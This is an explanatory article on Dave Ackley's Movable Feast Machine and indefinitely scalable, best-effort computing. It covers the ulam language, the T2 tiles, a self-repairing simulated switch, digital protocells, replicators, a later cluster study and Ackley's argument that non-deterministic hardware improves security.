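Michael Walfish of the University of Texas asked which computations the machine could represent. Ackley answered that it could handle any "stochastic flow-sorting", meaning tasks like the Demon Horde Sort. That category may be broader than it sounds, since the 2011 abstract already mentions "self-replicating programs" and Ackley's summer-school slides show how to store a program on the grid. A "base chain" is a string of linked atoms that each carry 16 bits of data. One element copies the chain, much as an enzyme copies DNA, and another executes the data as instructions. In the slides'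 version of the Demon Horde Sort, base chains and DReg build the Sorters and maintain their numbers.

A later method uses groups of atoms called λ-codons, each of which stands for a simple function. An evaluator atom carries the input from one codon to the next and applies each function in turn. If it starts with 3 and 4, a codon for addition turns them into 7, and a codon for doubling turns that into 14. The evaluator then becomes an output atom and carries the answer to the edge of the grid. According to a description that DonHopkins quotes, this method can express arbitrary computations, so the MFM is not restricted to sorting. The method may still be too slow or unreliable for most computations.

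Ackley and Cannon wanted programmers to recognize restricted forms of familiar ideas such as sequential code, integer arithmetic and pointers. At the end of the paper, they list reasons the machine might still be too painful to program. The atoms or event windows might be too small, the bonds between atoms might be too few or too short, or the grid might need more than two dimensions. They concede that these objections may well be right and propose to find out.

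Ackley later said in his retirement talk, which DonHopkins also quotes, that he kept the grid flat because he needed to "preserve one dimension to build the thing and fix it". A part in the middle of a solid block would be hard to repair. He thought adding a small, fixed number of layers would be fairly easy.

*Artificial life programming in the robust-first attractor* (2015) responded to the other doubts and introduced ulam, a programming language for writing elements. The paper puts "serious programmability" ahead of simplicity and ease of mathematical analysis, and supports its case with "anecdotal data from sample programs".

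## How the criteria shaped later hardware, software and claims about security

### From the 2009 tile to the T2

Ackley's hardware, the Illuminato X Machina, dates from 2009, two years before the paper. It is a small computer that plugs into identical copies of itself. In his 2016 overview of the Movable Feast Machine, Ackley still illustrated the design with prototype tile hardware from that time, and he wrote that his group had worked mostly in simulation.

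Ackley later began a new tile, the T2. A physicist who had followed his videos for several years wrote in a blog post, *Dave Ackley's T2-Tile Project, First Thoughts* (2019), that Ackley had started building hardware. Hurst (2021) reports in *Why we might transform computers into "tiles"* that by September 2021 Ackley had retired from the university and had several working prototypes. The T2 is a flat box with connectors on all four sides, and no tile is in charge of the others. People can plug in or unplug a tile while the rest keep working. A picture from one of the project's videos shows seven tiles running together.

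Seven tiles are enough to test the connectors and the locks between neighbours, but far too few to show the hardware errors that led Ackley to give up determinism. Meta reported about one silent error per 3.5 million processor-hours for its processors. At that rate, seven processors would make one error about every 57 years, so an engineer working with a machine this small has to cause the faults deliberately.

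Hurst compares the tiles to a data centre, where a technician can replace a dead server without stopping the others. In the interview, Ackley explains the need for tiles by saying that most people can't afford a data centre, so they buy one computer and hope it doesn't crash. A data centre also normally relies on fixed-length addresses and long-distance links, which indefinite scalability rules out.

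### Comparing tiles

Supercomputer rankings go by the total number of calculations a machine performs each second. For a machine with no maximum size, that total mostly shows how many tiles the owner has bought. A poor tile design can beat a good one on total speed if someone builds enough of it. More useful measures describe a fixed amount of the machine:

- Computing power per milligram is a tile's processing speed divided by its mass.
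- Communication speed is how far data travels across the grid in a second. It replaces the time needed to cross the whole machine, which has no fixed value.
- Events per site per second is the average event rate from Ackley's 2011 lecture. It shows how fast each part of the simulated grid advances.

A designer can improve one of these figures without making a better tile. Suppose the tile in the earlier example, with 1,000 sites and 100 events per site per second, weighs 100 grams. It then performs one event per second per milligram. If the designer halves the number of sites, the event rate per site doubles to 200 per second. The rate per milligram doesn't change, and the owner needs twice as many tiles to hold the same program.

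Ackley measures time in his simulations in average events per site, or AEPS. This is the number of events so far divided by the number of sites, so it doesn't depend on the hardware's speed. On the imaginary tile with 1,000 sites, 1,000 AEPS would take ten seconds.

### Programming in ulam

By 2016 Ackley had divided his proposal into three overlapping parts. Indefinite scalability applies to hardware and architecture. Robust-first computing is programming that puts robustness ahead of correctness and efficiency. Best-effort computing covers the system as a whole, in which neither hardware nor software guarantees correctness and both are meant to limit the harm from errors.

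The programming language ulam is the main tool for the second part. Fork Bomb, the element that copies itself over its neighbours, needs only one instruction:

`ew[1] = ew[0];`

Here `ew` is the event window, `ew[0]` is its central site and `ew[1]` is a site next to that one. With a separate setting, `\symmetries all`, the tile orients the window at random for each event. Without it, `ew[1]` would always be on the same side, and the copies would form a straight line.

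Ackley designed ulam to look familiar to users of object-oriented languages, in which programmers define types of object along with their data and behaviour. In ulam, an element is such a type and each atom is an object. The ulam compiler translates the program into C++, and a standard compiler turns that into machine code that the MFM simulator can load. In 2016 Ackley hoped that physical tiles would soon be able to load it too.

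The Fork Bomb program has no code for tiles, locks or borders, because the tile's control program handles them. This makes ulam much easier to write, but it doesn't make the programs robust. Fork Bomb is a valid program, and it destroys whatever is beside it. Programmers have to get robustness from the way their elements work together.

### A switch that rebuilds itself

Ackley's 2016 paper describes a simulated data switch that does this. A switch takes in pieces of data and sends each to the correct exit. This one starts as a single atom on a grid spread over four simulated tiles. The atom builds a box with four ports, adds a layer of inert wall atoms around it and fills the inside with evenly spaced routing atoms. The routing atoms detect nearby ports and pass the information to one another, which creates a trail of increasing signals towards each port. Data atoms, each carrying 32 bits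 of data and an eight-bit sequence number, follow the trails.

| Average events per site | State of the switch |
|---|---|
| 0 | A single atom |
| 1,000 | Fully built, with a backlog of data |
| 2,000 | Running smoothly |
| 2,500 | Ackley resets three of the four tiles |
| 3,000 | Almost healed |

After losing three-quarters of its hardware's contents, the switch was nearly whole again in 500 AEPS, half the time it had taken to build itself. No operator had to find the damage or reinstall anything. Ackley contrasts this with conventional software, which programmers construct once and then trust to stay intact. In robust-first computing, construction never really ends, so the same activity that builds a structure also repairs it.

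The test covers a fairly easy fault. A reset tile loses everything at once but works correctly afterwards, whereas a tile with a corrupted control program might keep sending bad data to its neighbours. At least one of the four tiles also had to escape the reset, because otherwise no atom would have been left to rebuild the switch from. Rebuilding the switch doesn't recover the data lost from the reset tiles. The sequence numbers could help a receiver detect a gap, but some other program would have to request the missing data.

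### Cells and replicators

The next step was a larger structure that could move. *Digital protocells with dynamic size, position, and topology* (Ackley, 2018) describes C211, a simulated cell for the MFM. Inside the cell, a loose mass of atoms passes messages from neighbour to neighbour to set a common direction of movement. A two-layer membrane surrounds this mass and adapts as it changes. The membrane atoms store no information and respond only to their surroundings.

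Ackley wrote C211 in SPLAT, an extension of ulam that lets the programmer describe an arrangement of atoms and the arrangement that should replace it. He could therefore program cells to split in two or merge using very little code. In 2011 Ackley and Cannon had worried that atoms might be too small for useful programs. C211 left dozens of bits unused in each atom, which is some evidence that atoms are large enough, at least for a cell that moves and divides.

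ALIFE 2023's *Timetable* (2023) lists Ackley's online talk "A Robust Programmable Replicator for an Indefinitely Scalable Machine" on 25 July, in a session on artificial chemistry, the study of simulated particles that combine and react. A replicator is a structure that makes copies of itself. Fork Bomb, a very simple replicator, only copies itself, while a programmable one can also carry instructions for other work. Von Neumann designed a programmable replicator for his cellular automaton, but it depended on every site following its rule perfectly.

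In Ackley's larger plan, software replicates so that it can spread onto new tiles by itself and keep spare copies in case some are lost. In a machine that never stops growing, nobody could install every program by hand. But the copying has to stop before it fills the grid, and a damaged replicator may pass its damage on to its copies.

### Scalability as a test for artificial life

Other researchers in artificial life, the study of lifelike processes in computers and other artificial systems, have used Ackley's criterion to judge their own models. Lance Williams, who had worked with Ackley on the MFM, predicted in 2014 that cellular automata without a global clock would replace the usual kind. His reasons were that a global clock violates Ackley's requirement and that an unsynchronized automaton can simulate any synchronized one, so researchers could still compute everything they could before.

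The criterion has also entered research on open-ended evolution, which tries to build simulations that keep producing new and more complex organisms. According to *An Overview of Open-Ended Evolution* (2019), researchers treat indefinitely scalable complexity as essentially a necessary condition for open-ended evolution. Under this condition, the complexity that a simulated world can support should grow in proportion to its size and running time.

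The overview describes a test by Channon on Geb, a simulated world of evolving creatures controlled by neural networks. Channon increased both the size of the world and the limit on neurons per creature. The complexity of the most complex creature kept rising, but only with the logarithm of the size. Each doubling of the world added the same amount of complexity, so going from 1,000 units of length to a million would add only as much as going from one to 1,000. This result gives the field a measurable milestone of the kind Gray wanted from a research goal, although no finite series of worlds can show that the rise continues forever.

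### Best-effort computing on an ordinary cluster

Moreno and colleagues tested one part of best-effort computing in their August 2026 study, the cluster experiment in which dropping synchronization raised efficiency from 47% to 92%. In the unsynchronized runs, a process put messages for its neighbours in a temporary store and kept running. If the store was full, the software could discard new messages instead of pausing.

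Besides simulating evolving cells, the researchers ran a graph-colouring task, in which each point on a grid has one of three colours and the goal is for every point to differ from its neighbours. A point that matches a neighbour may change to another colour at random, and the number of remaining matches measures the error. The researchers kept the work per process constant as they increased the number of processes from one to 64.

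| Effect of going from 1 to 64 processes | Synchronized | Best-effort |
|---|---|---|
| Loss of speed per process in graph colouring | 95% | 36% |
| Error in graph colouring | 4.5 times as high | 1.3 times as high |

At 64 processes, the best-effort version of the evolution simulation was 2.1 times as fast as the synchronized one, and the colouring program sped up even more. The simulated cells run programs of different lengths, so synchronized processes probably spend much of their time waiting for the slowest. The colouring program does very little calculation between messages, so waiting takes up a larger share of its running time.

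In runs with 256 processes, one faulty computer made some of the worst communication problems orders of magnitude worse but hardly affected the typical process. This agrees with Ackley's expectation that a local fault can stay local in a best-effort machine. In a synchronized machine, every process would have to wait for the faulty computer.

The drawback of this speed is that results can differ from run to run, so a researcher can't replay a run exactly to check it or find a bug. Repeating the experiment many times averages out random differences but doesn't remove bias. For example, an evolutionary program that doesn't wait for slow evaluations may favour solutions that are quick to test over better ones that take longer.

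The researchers also found a bias on the Cerebras chip, where groups of simulated organisms sent migrants to neighbouring processors. Slightly more migrants went in one direction than the other, and over many generations whole family lines drifted from the bottom of the chip to the top. The researchers noticed the drift only when they inspected the organisms' ancestry, and then corrected the bias. A best-effort program therefore needs checks for bias as well as for lost or damaged data.

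None of this tests indefinite scalability, because the cluster had a fixed size, ordinary deterministic processors and a fast network between all its computers. Its communication software also guaranteed delivery of every message a process sent, so messages could be lost only before they entered the network. The results are good evidence for dropping synchronization, but that is only one of the conventional features Ackley wants to give up. A closer test would link only neighbouring tiles, allow faults in both messages and processors, and check whether performance per tile drops as the machine grows.

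Ackley's work, including the 2023 replicator, targets specially built experimental hardware. Moreno and colleagues call his work "particularly ambitious, and outspoken", but they think researchers should instead adapt best-effort methods to the chips manufacturers are designing for AI, which are their most powerful. They accept that some fields, such as those with strict regulations, will still need reliable deterministic machines.

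### The security argument

In his 2016 paper, Ackley calls determinism "a perpetual computer security nightmare" because it encourages programmers to write efficient but fragile software and gives attackers "utter predictability" by default.

Predictability helps an attacker, who can buy the same model of computer as the victim, install the same program and look for an input that makes the program overwrite its own instructions. An attack that works on that computer will probably work on every machine with the same setup. On the MFM, the order of events changes from run to run, so an attack that needs a particular order might succeed only once in 1,000 attempts.

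But an attacker who can make 1,000 independent attempts would then have a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. Conventional computers can also be unpredictable where it matters. Many already load programs at random memory addresses to make attacks harder. Predictability alone is therefore a fairly weak reason to give up deterministic hardware.

Fragility is the better argument. The fictional narrator of Ackley's *The Path to Best Effort* (2018) ridicules letting a single processor handle everything from a computer's basic settings to its owner's medical and financial records. An intruder who controls that processor can reach all of it. A hostile MFM element can change only one small window at a time, so other elements have a chance to delete it or repair the damage. They can do this without identifying whether the damage came from an attacker or a hardware fault.

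Robust software throughout a system should make successful attacks rarer and less damaging, but Ackley doesn't expect it to stop every attack. He compares the benefit to that of sanitation and hygiene for public health, and says it won't be a "silver bullet miracle". Washing hands, for example, reduces infections in a city without guaranteeing that any one person stays well.

The comparison between attacks and random faults has a weakness, because attackers can choose where to strike. Extra copies protect against independent failures, but every MFM tile runs the same control program, so an attacker who finds a flaw in it can exploit every tile, however many the owner adds. The scalability criteria could also make an infection harder to remove. As Fork Bomb shows, a hostile element needs very little code to spread, and a machine without a global reset has no simple way to clear it from every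 tile at once.

The data switch in Ackley's 2016 paper recovered from the loss of three tiles, but the paper doesn't include a simulated attack. A convincing security test would need an opponent who knows how the switch works and can keep interfering while it repairs itself.

### Ackley's remarks on AI

Ackley wrote the 2016 paper for AAAI, a large AI conference, where it was among the winners of a "blue sky" ideas competition. Its comments on AI are mainly about how researchers work. AI researchers have long been divided into "neats", who prefer formal methods with clear rules, and "scruffies", who combine whatever seems to work. Ackley argues that deterministic hardware has given the neats a home advantage because it carries out their logic exactly. He thinks the neats should try "playing an away game" because the drawbacks of that advantage have become too great.

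Moreno and colleagues give stochastic gradient descent as an example of the AI methods that already tolerate some disorder. It is the standard way of training neural networks, and it improves a network through many small adjustments based on random samples of data. An occasional late or missing adjustment often does little harm, so the method is a good candidate for best-effort computing, although silent hardware errors can still do lasting damage during training.

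Ackley came closer to discussing safety in a March 2016 statement that Wright (2016) published in *Great Innovative Idea*. He wrote of computers in general that thorough robustness was "virtually nonexistent in computing today" and that this was becoming riskier as people gave machines more responsibilities in the real world. He added that his group was working on "quantified correctness", a formal way to study average and worst-case robustness, which would help with the question Toby Murray had asked in 2011 about measuring the machine's errors.

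Ackley returned to scalability in a discussion of evolutionary computation, which uses mutation and selection to improve programs or designs. *Frontiers in Evolutionary Computation* (2021) records an objection that the real obstacle might be time, since natural evolution had billions of years. He accepted the general point but thought more modest applications could still make progress. Researchers would have to be clear about which shortcuts they had taken and how those affected their methods' scalability.
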